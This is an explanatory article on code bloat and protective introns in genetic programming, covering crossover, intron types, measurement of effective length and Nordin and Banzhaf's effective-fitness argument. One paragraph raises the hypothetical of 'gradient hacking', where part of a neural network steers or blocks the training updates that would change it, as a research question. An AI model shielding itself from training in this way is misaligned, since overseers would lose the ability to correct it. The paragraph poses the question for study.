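# Code bloat and protective introns in genetic programming

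## Genetic programming and the growth of its programs

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that breeds computer programs. A run starts with a population of random programs, scores each on a task, and makes new programs by recombining and altering the better ones, generation after generation. The computer scientist John Koza established the method with a book in 1992, and people have since used it to fit curves to data and to design antennas and electronic circuits.

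Genetic programming usually produces programs that are longer than they need to be. They accumulate code that does nothing, and this can continue long after the programs have stopped improving. Researchers call this growth *bloat* and the idle code *introns*, after the stretches of a gene's transcript that a cell cuts out before it builds a protein. One of the oldest of several competing explanations is that introns protect the working code from recombination, which cuts programs at random places and usually harms them. If a program has plenty of idle code, the cut is more likely to fall there and do no harm.

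### How GP breeds programs

Most GP systems store a program as a tree. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, give the example max(x + x, x + 3 × y). The function max is at the top, with two additions beneath it and a multiplication beneath one of the additions. These inner nodes are the tree's *functions*, and the leaves (here x, y and the constant 3) are its *terminals*. A program's size is usually measured by its number of nodes, which is nine in this example. In *linear GP*, a program is instead a list of instructions executed from top to bottom, each of which reads from and writes to a few memory cells. Its size is the number of instructions. The distinction matters because some findings about idle code hold for lists but not for trees.

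The user chooses which functions and terminals the programs may contain. Because recombination can put any piece of code beneath any function, every function has to accept any value that another piece might return. Division by zero can crash a program, so GP systems commonly replace division with a "protected" version that returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

To score a program, the system runs it on a set of *fitness cases*, inputs or situations on which the user can judge its behaviour. Poli and colleagues work through a run whose goal is to find an expression equal to x² + x + 1. The fitness cases are the 21 values of x from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and a program's score is the sum of its absolute errors across these cases. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The score depends only on the program's output, so a long program and a short one that return the same 21 numbers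 get the same score.

The system then selects parents, most commonly by tournament selection, in which it draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Only the ranking matters, so a program that is far better than the rest cannot dominate the next generation at once. A mediocre program still becomes a parent now and then, when the others drawn with it are worse.

*Variation operators* create new programs by changing existing ones. The main one in tree GP is *subtree crossover*, which picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first parent's node with a copy of the subtree at the second's. *Subtree mutation* replaces a random subtree of a single parent with a newly generated random one. Both operators select the code to replace regardless of what that code does. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the offspring and mutation about 1%,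 while most of the rest are unaltered copies of good programs. The offspring form the next generation and the cycle repeats, typically for ten to fifty generations with a population of at least 500.

### One crossover by hand

The worked run in the *Field Guide* has a population of only four, which makes it easy to follow. Crossover takes 1 + x × x as the first parent and (x + 1) − 0 as the second. In the first parent it picks one of the two leaves marked x inside the product. In the second it picks the plus sign, and with it the whole subtree x + 1. The book keeps only the offspring built on the first parent, but carrying the exchange through in both directions gives two:

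| Program | Nodes | Simplifies to | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent: 1 + x × x | 5 | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| Second parent: (x + 1) − 0 | 5 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| First offspring: 1 + (x + 1) × x | 7 | x² + x + 1 | 0 |
| Second offspring: x − 0 | 3 | x | 28.7 |

This exchange has produced one perfect program and one badly damaged one. The second offspring results from *destructive crossover*, meaning a crossover whose offspring is less fit than its parent. The example makes crossover look more successful than it usually is, since perfect offspring are very rare in practice and damaged ones are common.

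The second parent also contains a small intron, "− 0". Deleting its two nodes would not change the output on any fitness case. The random generator that built the first population produced it by chance.

Three nodes moved one way and one moved the other, so one offspring gained two nodes and the other lost two. The parents had ten nodes in total, and so do the offspring. Any exchange of subtrees keeps the total the same. If a parent of size m gives up a subtree of size a and receives one of size b, while a parent of size n does the reverse, the offspring have m − a + b and n − b + a nodes, which add up to m + n. A system that keeps only one offspring per crossover can get a larger or a smaller one, but either parent is equally likely to come first, so the gains and losses balance on average.

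Crossover alone therefore leaves average size where it was. Poli and colleagues give the exact statement for a whole population under selection and symmetric crossover (symmetric in that the choice of cutting points does not depend on the order of the parents):

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t+1) is the mean program size in the next generation, E marks an expected value, ℓ runs over all program sizes, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ from generation t. Crossover has dropped out of the formula. Subtracting the present mean gives the expected change:

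E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

where Φ(ℓ, t) is the share of programs of size ℓ in the present generation. Suppose half the programs have 5 nodes and half have 15, for a mean of 10. If selection picks the longer ones 60% of the time, the expected mean of the next generation is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11. If it picks them half the time, the mean stays at 10, however much crossover shuffles the pieces. The equation does not say why selection would pick longer programs more often than their numbers warrant. It says that selection must do so if programs are to grow, and every explanation of bloat has to respect that.

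### Bloat

Some growth is part of solving the problem. With the four arithmetic functions, x and constants, the smallest tree that computes x² + x + 1 has seven nodes, so a population of smaller trees has to grow before it can succeed. In the example above, two extra nodes produced a perfect score, and growing from seven nodes to seventy would not improve it. Poli and colleagues therefore use the word bloat only for growth in program size without a significant return in fitness, and Silva and Costa (2009) define it in almost the same terms in *Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming*. Bloat is harder to distinguish from useful growth on a real problem, where nobody knows the size of the smallest solution. The usual sign is that average size stays fairly flat for some generations and then climbs fast, while fitness does not climb with it.

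Koza observed the growth of programs before it had a settled name. According to Silva and Costa's history of the subject, most of the evolved programs in his 1992 book contained pieces that he could remove without changing the results. He cleaned up the final programs by hand and limited tree depth to keep crossover from producing very large programs. By 1994 the growth was well known among practitioners, and Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, recorded two names for it, "bloating" and "the size problem". Tackett also credited Andrew Singleton with the first version of the protective explanation, which dated from 1993 and was called "defense against crossover".

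Peter Angeline introduced the word "intron" to genetic programming (GP) in a 1994 chapter, and researchers have disagreed since then about whether such idle code helps or hinders. Angeline believed that introns emerge on their own to protect a developing program from crossover, and he considered them an asset. He later remarked that colleagues who used the word "bloating" showed that they thought the extra code was bad. He also warned against suppressing introns, in case the success of GP depended on them.

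Most practitioners think bloat hinders GP, and the most obvious reason is that larger programs take longer to run. Poli and colleagues approximate the running time of a GP project by multiplying the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases. A single run of 50 generations with 500 programs and 21 fitness cases evaluates about 10 million nodes if the programs average 20 nodes each. At 2,000 nodes each, it evaluates about a billion, and if the additional nodes are introns, the answers are no better. Programs can grow much larger than 2,000 nodes. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let some grow past a hundred million.

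Bloat also undermines one attraction of GP, that a person can in principle read the formulas it produces. Tackett wanted to find out what evolved programs had learned about a problem by extracting their most useful subexpressions, and he named program size as the main obstacle. Large programs may also do worse on inputs outside the fitness cases. The search can also stall, because when most of a program is idle, crossover mostly exchanges code that has no effect on the output. Silva and Costa describe stagnation as a frequent result.

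This growth is puzzling because the fitness function in a run like the one above contains no term for size. Adding a hundred idle nodes to a program doesn't change its outputs, so it doesn't change its score or its chances in a tournament. Terence Soule studied code growth on three test problems from very different fields and found that unnecessary code increased over time out of proportion to any gain in solution quality, so a quirk of one problem or function set is unlikely to be the cause.

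Tackett's results suggest that programs grow because of selection, not random drift alone. He compared six combinations of selection and recombination methods on a test problem, and in the first few generations average program size grew in proportion to the strength of selection. Programs stayed the same size only when he both chose and recombined parents at random. His evidence is limited to those early generations, because a cap on program size and the fixed size of the best solution flattened the curves afterward. But Silva and Costa cite several later experiments in which growth also disappeared under random selection, and the size equation supports the same conclusion.

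So selection drives the growth even though the fitness score does not include length, which means length must affect fitness indirectly. According to the protective account, idle code does not improve the fitness of the program that carries it, but it makes crossover less likely to ruin that program's descendants. Rival accounts point instead to, for example, the large number of long programs that behave alike, or the poor scores of very short ones.

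### Neural networks and gradient descent

If the protective account is right, a search with no foresight has produced structure that protects programs from the changes the search itself makes. That would be of interest outside GP because most machine learning now relies on a different search, training neural networks by gradient descent.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called *parameters*. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Ordinary training changes only the parameters and leaves the connections between units fixed.

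The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, much as total error did in the GP run. Its *gradient* is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for a small number called the learning rate, one step is

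θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight w. If the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 4 × (2w − 6) = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step takes w from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large network repeats the same step with millions or billions of parameters, usually estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time.

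Crossover changes programs at random and selection then sorts the results, whereas gradient descent uses the loss to calculate which way to move. Genetic programming also keeps a population of programs, while gradient descent generally keeps one network. Crossover cuts a program in one place and can remove a large piece of it, but a gradient step can adjust every parameter slightly. Because a gradient step makes no single cut, it is far from obvious that idle material could protect a network by absorbing the damage.

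The question has some practical relevance to AI safety, where researchers discuss a hypothetical case called *gradient hacking*, in which part of a network steers or blocks the training updates that would change it. GP looks like a precedent for at least the blocking, and it does not require the programs to plan. If blind selection can produce structure that shields a program from its own variation operator, can gradient training do the same?

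## What counts as an intron

An *intron* is code that one could delete without changing the program's output on any fitness case, like the "− 0" in the crossover example. An *exon*, also called effective or active code, is code that affects the output, like the x + 1 in the same program.

Crossover replaces code rather than deleting it, and replacing an intron can be harmless or can ruin the program, depending on the intron. *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) describes introns as areas of a program that serve no functional purpose, a loose definition that covers both kinds. The protective explanation of bloat needs introns that crossover can replace harmlessly, because an intron that ruins the program when it changes only gives crossover one more place to do damage.

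The cases below show how much introns vary. A, B, E and X stand for subtrees, which may be large, and x is the program's input.

| Code | Idle part | Can changing the idle part change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| IF FALSE THEN A ELSE B | A | No. A never runs. |
| 0 × X | X | No. The product is zero whatever X returns. |
| E + (X − X) | + (X − X) | Yes. If one X changes and the other doesn't, they no longer cancel. |
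| NOT NOT X | both NOTs | Yes. Losing one NOT reverses the answer. |
| E + 1/X, where X is very large | + 1/X | Hardly at all if the new X is also large, but a great deal if it is small. |
| IF x < 4 THEN x × x ELSE 0 + 0, where every fitness case has x below 4 | 0 + 0 | Not on the fitness cases, but yes on inputs of 4 or more. |

### Deleting code and changing it

Soule and Foster (1998) separated the two properties in *Removal Bias*. A node is *inoperative* if the output stays the same when the subtree that starts at that node is replaced with a *no-operation*, an instruction that does nothing. It is *inviable* if no replacement would change the output. Inviable code is always inoperative, since a no-operation is one possible replacement. But some inoperative code is not inviable, such as X − X in the table, which a no-operation can replace although most other code would change the sum.

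Soule and Foster also showed that every node below an inviable node is inviable. Changing a node inside a subtree is one way of replacing the subtree, and replacing an inviable subtree never has any effect. An inviable subtree can therefore grow to any size and still have no effect.

Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) had already described nearly the same category in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*. Their *absolute intron* is a block of code that neither affects the output nor is sensitive to crossover. They give the example of a block that runs only if 2 < 1.

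Inviable code needs other code to make it inviable. Luke (2000) calls this other code an *invalidator* in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*. In 0 × X, the invalidator is the multiplication by zero, and in the IF FALSE case it is the condition. An invalidator is not itself an intron, because replacing the 0 with a 1 would make X affect the result. But it can be very small compared with the code it disables. If X has 50 nodes, the invalidator adds only two, and crossover can replace the subtree at any of the 50 nodes without changing the result.

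The same piece of code can be an intron in one place and an invalidator in another. In E + (X − X), the expression X − X is an intron because adding zero has no effect. In A × (X − X), it affects the result by supplying the zero that makes A inviable.

Code in the unused branch of an IF FALSE is slightly more reliably an intron than X in 0 × X, because the branch never runs. In 0 × X, the program runs X before the multiplication discards the result. If X contains functions that steer a robot, the robot still moves, so X is not an intron.

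In a tree, the double negation in NOT NOT X does not protect X from crossover. Subtree crossover cannot replace either NOT without also removing X, which is working code. Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic Programming*, make the general point that introns in the middle of working code rarely protect against crossover, because crossover also exchanges the working code on either side. They expected runaway growth to come mostly from introns at the ends of branches.

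Inoperative code that is still viable can sometimes survive crossover unharmed. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that if crossover swaps two such segments between programs, neither program's output changes. The safety of this code therefore depends on the code in the rest of the population.

### Which inputs count

Code may also be idle on some inputs but not others. Nordin and Banzhaf call an intron *global* if it is idle for every valid input, and *local* if it is idle for the current fitness cases but perhaps not for other inputs. The last case in the table is their example of a local intron. The task is to square a number, and the fitness cases are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program gets a perfect score without running its ELSE branch, but for an input of 5 it returns 0 instead of 25. Deleting everything except x × x would not change the score, and would make the program correct for every input.

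During a run, selection compares programs only on the fitness cases, so a local intron can protect a program from harmful crossover just as well as a global one can. The difference matters when someone later uses the program on new data, where a local intron may affect the output.

Four of the five types of intron in Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996), *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, a chapter mainly about introns that the programmer supplies on purpose, combine the two distinctions:

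| | For every valid input | For the fitness cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the code never changes the output | Type 1: X in 0 × X | Type 2: a branch that no fitness case reaches |
| Deleting the code changes nothing, but replacing it may | Type 3: the two NOTs in NOT NOT X | Type 4: the max and the 0 in max(x, 0), if no fitness case is negative |

Only types 1 and 2 matter for protection. Anyone shortening a finished program can safely delete code of types 1 and 3, but should be more careful with the other two.

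Type 5 covers code that has only a small effect on the result. Nordin and colleagues give each node a number for its sensitivity to crossover, instead of a yes or a no. If a program adds 1/X to its result and X is a million, that term adds one millionth. Replacing X with another subtree that returns a large value would hardly change the sum, but a subtree that returned 0.5 would make the term 2. At the extreme, exp(exp(20)) is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, so in most systems any normal number divided by it comes out as zero. The numerator is then inviable in practice, although it would still affect the exact mathematical result.

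Sensitivity also depends on the variation operator. When Banzhaf and colleagues raised the mutation rate in a system that evolves machine code, they found many instructions of the form r1 := r2 >> r3. This shift divides r2 by 2 to the power r3 and drops the remainder. If r3 is 20, every value of r2 from 0 to just over a million gives zero, so a mutation that alters r2 often has no effect on the result. Introns like r1 := r1 + 0 were more typical of runs with a lot of crossover, and a mutation can easily turn one of those into working code. We would expect this difference if introns persist because they withstand whichever operator is in use, but the observation comes from a single system.

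### Idle instructions in linear programs

Linear GP programs can contain what Brameier (2004), in *On Linear Genetic Programming*, calls *structural introns*, instructions that write to a memory cell whose value, from that point on, never reaches the output. Trees cannot contain these because every node passes its value up towards the root. They have only *semantic introns*, which are connected to the output but whose calculations don't affect it, such as multiplying by 1.

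In the following program, the input x starts in cell a, and the output is whatever a holds at the end.

| Line | Instruction | Result | Working or idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b := a + 1 | x + 1 | working |
| 2 | c := b × 3 | 3x + 3 | idle |
| 3 | b := b × a | x² + x | working |
| 4 | c := c − a | 2x + 3 | idle |
| 5 | a := b + 1 | x² + x + 1 | working |

Brameier's algorithm finds structural introns by reading the program backwards and keeping a list of the cells that still matter. At the end of the program, only a matters. Line 5 writes to a, so it is working code, and because it reads b, b replaces a on the list. Line 4 writes to c, which is not on the list, so it is idle. Line 3 writes to b, so it is working, and it reads both b and a, so both now matter. Line 2 writes to c again and is idle, and line 1 writes to b and is working. The pass takes about as long as running the program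 on one fitness case.

Changing a structural intron can still affect the output. Altering line 2 to c := b − 7 has no effect, but altering it to b := b × 3 makes the program compute 3x² + 3x + 1. A change elsewhere can also activate idle lines. If line 5 reads c instead of b, lines 2 and 4 become active, line 3 becomes idle, and the output is 2x + 4. Brameier notes that a small mutation can switch many earlier instructions on or off in this way.

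Semantic introns are much harder to find. Brameier lists eight kinds, from adding zero to nesting contradictory conditions, such as "if r > 2" followed by "if r ≤ 1". He recommends leaving 0 out of the constants available to programs, since it is of little use in calculation and makes idle code easy to build. Programs can still compute zero as r − r, but variation breaks this longer construction more easily. He expects programs to evolve fewer semantic introns when structural ones are readily available. This assumes that programs benefit from introns of some kind, which is disputed.

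Because the backward pass takes little computation, Brameier's system copies the working instructions into a separate buffer before scoring a program, and runs only the copy. If a share p of the code is idle, scoring becomes roughly 1/(1 − p) times faster, or five times faster when 80% is idle. The complete program, including its introns, stays in the population.

Cells similarly cut the introns out of a gene's transcript, which is why Brameier thinks the word "intron" suits linear GP better than tree GP. According to Roy and Gilbert (2006), in *The evolution of spliceosomal introns*, some species whose cells have a nucleus have fewer than 100 introns and others have hundreds of thousands, and biologists disagree about whether natural selection favours introns, opposes them or does neither. *Minimal Introns Are Not "Junk"* (2002) argues that the shortest ones speed up the export of RNA from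 the nucleus, but according to *Introns in gene evolution* (2003), the biologist Cavalier-Smith suggested in 1985 that introns were selfish DNA, which spreads without benefiting the cell. The biology therefore can't settle whether introns in GP are useful, and Banzhaf and colleagues add that nothing in nature corresponds to the runaway growth of introns in GP. Before the debate in GP began, Levenick (1991), in *Inserting Introns Improves Genetic Algorithm Success Rate*, had already borrowed the idea from biology and put introns by hand into genetic algorithms, a related method that usually evolves strings of symbols instead of programs.

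### Measuring the working part

The *absolute length* of a program is its total size, and its *effective length* is the size of its exons alone. The ratio of the two is central to the protective argument and is part of a corrected measure of success called effective fitness.

Nordin and Banzhaf evolved lists of arithmetic instructions to fit a polynomial on ten fitness cases, and measured effective length with a *no-operation test*. They replaced each instruction in turn with a no-operation and reran the program. If all ten outputs stayed the same, they counted the instruction as an intron. Effective length was the absolute length minus the introns. Over 40 generations, effective length fell after an early phase of rapid improvement and then stayed small, even as absolute length began to grow exponentially.

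Because the test checks one instruction at a time, it misses groups of instructions that have no effect together but do individually. For example, removing either instruction from the pair a := a + 1 and a := a − 1 changes the output, so the test counts both as working code, although removing both would change nothing. The test therefore finds too few introns and overestimates the effective length. Nordin and Banzhaf call their figure a lower bound on effective length, but with respect to such pairs it is an upper bound. They think the error is small because crossover easily breaks these pairs, and in their experiments single instructions with no effect soon replaced the few pairs found in the first generations.

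Duplicated code can cause the opposite error. If a program contains `a := b + 1` twice in a row, either copy can be removed without changing the output, but not both. A test that restores each instruction before trying the next will count both as introns. Brameier's version avoids this by leaving each idle instruction out while it tests the rest.

The test is also slow. For a program of 200 instructions and 100 fitness cases, it takes up to about 4 million instruction executions, compared with 20,000 for ordinary scoring. Testing every pair, triple and larger group would find the combinations that the simple test misses, but even a program of 20 instructions has more than a million such groups. Brameier points out that no algorithm can find all the introns in programs with unrestricted loops, because it would have to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general.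 Without such loops, finding them all is possible in principle, but reducing an expression to its shortest equivalent is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A program's effective length can be greater than the length of the shortest program that does the same job. If a program adds 1 to a cell twice, neither instruction is an intron, but a single instruction that adds 2 could replace both.

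A recent method for trees removes many cancelling pairs and shortens some needlessly long exons. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) distinguish the *genotype*, the full tree that crossover and mutation act on, from the *phenotype*, the part that determines the program's behaviour. Their method records what every subtree returns on all the training cases and finds subtrees that return the same values. It replaces the largest of these with the smallest one that matches it, and repeats until no matches are left. E + (X − X) returns the same values as E, so it shrinks to E. The expression x + x + x shrinks to 3 × x if the tree contains 3 × x elsewhere.

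Banzhaf and Bakurov applied the method to programs evolved on five real-world regression problems, with 30 runs of 100 generations and no limit on tree depth. The phenotypes that reproduced the original outputs were two to three times smaller than the full trees, so roughly half to two thirds of the average tree was dispensable. Banzhaf and colleagues reported a similar share in 1998, 40% to 60%, for the early and middle parts of runs, but "almost all" for later generations. Part of the gap with that later figure may exist because the 2024 study used only the four arithmetic operations, so its programs could not build branches that never run. The method may also leave some idle code, since it can only substitute subtrees that the tree already contains.

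Banzhaf and Bakurov also treated subtrees as equivalent when their outputs were merely close, and these approximate phenotypes were 10 to 20 times smaller than the full trees. But this removes code that does affect the output. The best programs got worse, and in one example the rougher approximations reduced a program to a single node, which was of little use. The two- to threefold reduction found with exact equivalence is therefore the better estimate of how much of a tree had no effect on the output.

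In the same study, trees became larger when the mutation probability was 0.8 and the crossover probability 0.2 than when the rates were reversed. Banzhaf and Bakurov suggest that mutation was the more destructive operator and that bloat was a protective response to it, though they did not test this against other explanations. The exact phenotypes also grew after the first few generations, but much more slowly than the full trees. Either the working code was also getting longer, or the method had missed some introns.

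## The argument that introns protect working code

Crossover can replace inviable code, such as X in 0 × X, without changing what a program does. The protective explanation of bloat builds on this, and its argument has five premises:

1. Most crossovers that hit working code make the program worse.
2. Crossover picks the place to cut without regard to what is there.
3. Each offspring suffers a fixed number of cuts, usually one, however long the program is.
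4. Idle code costs a program nothing.
5. Offspring inherit most of their parent's idle code.

Suppose a program has 30 working nodes and 10 inviable ones. A random crossover cut hits working code 75% of the time. With 270 inviable nodes, it does so only 10% of the time, so crossover damages far fewer of the program's offspring. The extra nodes have no disadvantage to offset this benefit, and the offspring inherit them, so the next generation has the same advantage. Programs with more inviable nodes therefore leave more intact descendants, and the average program gets longer.

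### Where the argument came from

Andrew Singleton first made this argument in 1993, and several people reached the same conclusion within about two years. In *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence*, Angeline (1994) considered protection by introns the most important of GP's emergent properties.

Blickle and Thiele (1994), in *Genetic Programming and Redundancy*, described a feedback loop in which trees with more redundant code are more likely to survive crossover, so redundant code makes up a growing share of the surviving trees. Crossover then cuts into redundant code even more often, which again favours the most redundant trees.

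Tackett, who had credited Singleton with the idea, doubted it. When he evolved programs to pick out targets in images, the best of the good programs were usually the smallest, and he wrote that this ran counter to the idea that selection makes programs grow. He also mentioned a control experiment in which programs grew faster without selection than with it, but the selection experiments later in the same thesis suggest the opposite. His observation about small programs isn't a strong objection to the protective argument either, because that argument is about how well a program's offspring do and doesn't require long programs to score better than short ones.

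McPhee and Miller (1995), in *Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming*, put the argument in terms of copying. A program replicates accurately if its offspring compute the same function it does. Once a program is among the best in the population, most changes make it worse, so programs that replicate accurately have an advantage. McPhee and Miller showed mathematically, for certain cases, that among fit trees, larger ones are more likely to have equivalent offspring, and that this increases the average size of fit trees.

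Replication accuracy covers more than introns. If crossover replaces x + x with 2 × x, it changes working code, but the offspring is still an accurate copy. The concept is also less tied to damage, since the only criterion is whether behaviour stays the same.

McPhee and Miller's experiments mostly agreed with their analysis, but some did not show the expected growth, so they concluded that growth is common but not universal. They also found that large inert subtrees made a solution harder to discover, but once a program had found a solution, these subtrees helped the population converge on it. They advised against function sets that make irrelevant subtrees easy to build.

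### How safe the premises are

There is good evidence that crossover usually does harm. Nordin and Banzhaf recorded how each crossover in one early generation of a run changed the program's error. Most commonly, the error more than doubled. The second most common result was no change, and improvements were much rarer than damage.

Crossover is designed to cut programs at random points, regardless of which code is working. In Langdon's long runs, for example, every node was equally likely to be the cutting point. Some systems favour inner nodes over leaves, but they still do not distinguish working code from the rest.

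Inheritance is also fairly reliable in tree GP. The offspring gets its root from one parent, and Langdon notes that this parent typically supplies most of the code. If the cut falls inside an intron, the offspring keeps all of that parent's working code and any padding outside the replaced subtree.

The number of cuts is a less obvious assumption, and the argument fails without it. Suppose that mutation can strike every node independently, with probability m. The chance that all C_e working nodes escape is

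(1 − m)^C_e

The program's total length does not appear in this formula. With 30 working nodes and m = 1/40, the working code escapes mutation about 47% of the time, whether the program has 10 idle nodes or 270. A longer program receives more mutations, but the additional ones fall on the additional code. Idle code helps only if it receives a cut that would otherwise have hit working code.

*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) provides an experimental case by simulating agents that live on limited resources and run evolved linear programs. The programs bloated in one unusual configuration, where births used no resources and every agent died within its first cycle of actions. Longer programs had an advantage when mutation could occur only once per program, but not when it could occur at each instruction. The result matches the calculation, although the operator was mutation, not crossover,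 and the published evidence comes mainly from one representative run.

In the same simulation, idle code sometimes put programs at a disadvantage. Most configurations limited computing capacity, so executing idle instructions left a program less capacity for useful ones, and bloated programs were outcompeted. In an ordinary GP run, idle code is not a disadvantage unless the user adds a penalty for size or the program reaches a size limit.

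### Effective fitness

Nordin and Banzhaf turned the argument into an equation. They assumed *fitness-proportional selection*, in which a program's expected number of copies is proportional to its fitness. Fitness here is a number that is higher for better programs, unlike the error scores used earlier. The equation uses these quantities:

- P(t) is the share of generation t that consists of copies of a given program.
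- f is the program's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population.
- p_c is the crossover rate, the probability that a copy undergoes crossover.
- C_e is the program's effective length, and C_a is its absolute length.
- p_d is the probability that a crossover that hits working code makes the program worse.

With selection alone, the program's share in the next generation would be

P(t+1) = P(t) × f / f̄

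A program 20% fitter than average would increase its share by 20%. Crossover then damages some of the copies. A copy undergoes crossover with probability p_c, the cut hits working code with probability C_e/C_a, and a hit does harm with probability p_d. Crossover therefore damages a fraction p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a of the copies, and the rest still behave as the original did:

P(t+1) ≈ P(t) × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a)

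A copy that crossover has changed only in an inviable part counts as intact, because its behaviour is the same. Multiplying f by the last bracket gives what Nordin and Banzhaf call *effective fitness*:

f_e = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a)

The program's share then changes by the factor f_e / f̄, so selection and crossover together have the same effect as selection alone acting on the lower, corrected fitness.

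The result resembles Holland's schema theorem, an older formula for how pieces of code spread in genetic algorithms. The result slightly underestimates the program's share, because crossover between other programs occasionally recreates the program. Nordin and Banzhaf say that similar reasoning applies to many other selection methods. The exact numbers would change, however, under methods such as tournament selection, where only ranking counts.

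Suppose that p_c is 0.9 and p_d is 0.8, and compare two programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness f | 10 | 9 |
| Working nodes | 30 of 40 | 30 of 300 |
| C_e/C_a | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Share of copies damaged | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 7.2% |
| Effective fitness f_e | 10 × 0.46 = 4.6 | 9 × 0.928 = 8.35 |

Program A is better at the task, but B spreads faster. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of about 1.8 each generation, so if the two start equally common and neither changes, B outnumbers A by about 20 to 1 after five generations. B would spread as fast as A even if its fitness were only 5. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that B's advantage is usually undesirable, since the user wants the program that does the task best.

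### Diminishing returns from padding

More padding cannot raise effective fitness without limit. Here is what happens to program A if its fitness stays at 10 and its working code at 30 nodes while only the padding grows:

| Absolute length | C_e/C_a | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 4.60 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 6.40 |
| 120 | 0.25 | 8.20 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 9.28 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 9.64 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 9.93 |

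Effective fitness cannot exceed 10, the program's ordinary fitness. Each doubling of the length halves the remaining loss, so the first 20 nodes of additional padding add 1.8 to effective fitness, while the last 2,400 add less than 0.3. Once programs are nearly all padding, a longer program has almost no advantage over a shorter one.

Protection therefore adds roughly the same number of nodes in each generation, as long as the spread of program sizes stays in proportion to the mean, so programs grow steadily rather than exponentially. For example, suppose every program in a population has a fitness of 10 and 30 working nodes, but half the programs have 200 nodes and half have 400. If damaged offspring leave no descendants, the longer programs make up 51.5% of the intact copies, and the mean length rises from 300 to about 303. If every program were ten times longer with the same amount of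 working code, the longer half would have a smaller advantage, but the difference in length would be larger, and the mean would rise from 3,000 to about 3,003. This equation alone cannot account for prolonged exponential growth.

The equation also leaves out improvements. As Banzhaf and Bakurov point out, padding that makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve. In program B, 90% of cuts fall on idle code. If all of that code is inviable, at least 90% of crossovers cannot produce a better program. This omission matters little for predicting which existing program will spread when harmful crossovers greatly outnumber helpful ones. It matters more to a user waiting for a better program. Lee Altenberg proposed soft brood selection to counteract what he called "highly conservative code" and to favour code that is easier to improve. In this method, each mating produces many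 offspring, and only the better ones go on.

### Pressure to shorten the working code

Effective fitness depends on the ratio C_e/C_a, so a program can also raise it by having less working code. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore predicted that evolution would compress the exons while the whole program grew. They argued that GP favours short solutions after all, and that people had missed this because they measured absolute length.

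The pressure can be strong enough to favor a less accurate program. Suppose a variant of program A lacks 15 of A's 30 working nodes and has a fitness of 9 instead of 10. It still has the 10 idle nodes, so 15 of its 25 nodes are working, and its effective fitness is 9 × (1 − 0.72 × 0.6) = 5.1. That is more than A's 4.6, so the variant spreads and displaces A. Nordin and Banzhaf warn that evolution may settle on a short, incomplete solution in this way and never reach a longer, complete one.

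Shortening the working code, however, only helps a program that has some introns. In a program with none, C_e/C_a is 1 at any length, and every cut hits working code. By this formula, a program of thirty working nodes is no worse off than one of fifteen if neither has introns.

Compression can help a program generalize. To square the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, a program could list the four answers or compute x × x. Both programs would get a perfect score, but x × x has much less working code for crossover to hit, and it is also correct for every other number. Nordin and Banzhaf suggest that pressure toward shorter working code is one reason why evolved programs often work on inputs outside the fitness cases.

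Nordin and Banzhaf applied the same reasoning to subroutines. If a program uses the same block of 10 nodes in three places, the block takes up 30 nodes of working code. Storing it once and calling it three times, at one node per call, takes 13 nodes plus a small overhead. The program with the subroutine then has a higher effective fitness, although it computes the same thing. They had only initial experiments to support this.

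A limit on program size strengthens the pressure. Programs that reach the limit can no longer add padding, so they can lower the ratio only by reducing their effective length. In Nordin and Banzhaf's system, a tight limit sometimes led to a good solution sooner, but often the pressure became too great and the run never reached the best one.

### Restricting where crossover may cut

Padding and compression both let crossover cut anywhere. Nordin and Banzhaf also described reducing the damage by allowing crossover only at certain points. A program could carry markers for these points, and the markers could evolve with the rest of the code. Nordin and Banzhaf compared this to sexual reproduction, where, by their account, recombination in higher species happens only at well-defined places. This protection doesn't require a program to grow.

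Their system already had a simple, fixed version of it. The system stored each instruction as 32 bits and allowed crossover to cut only between instructions.

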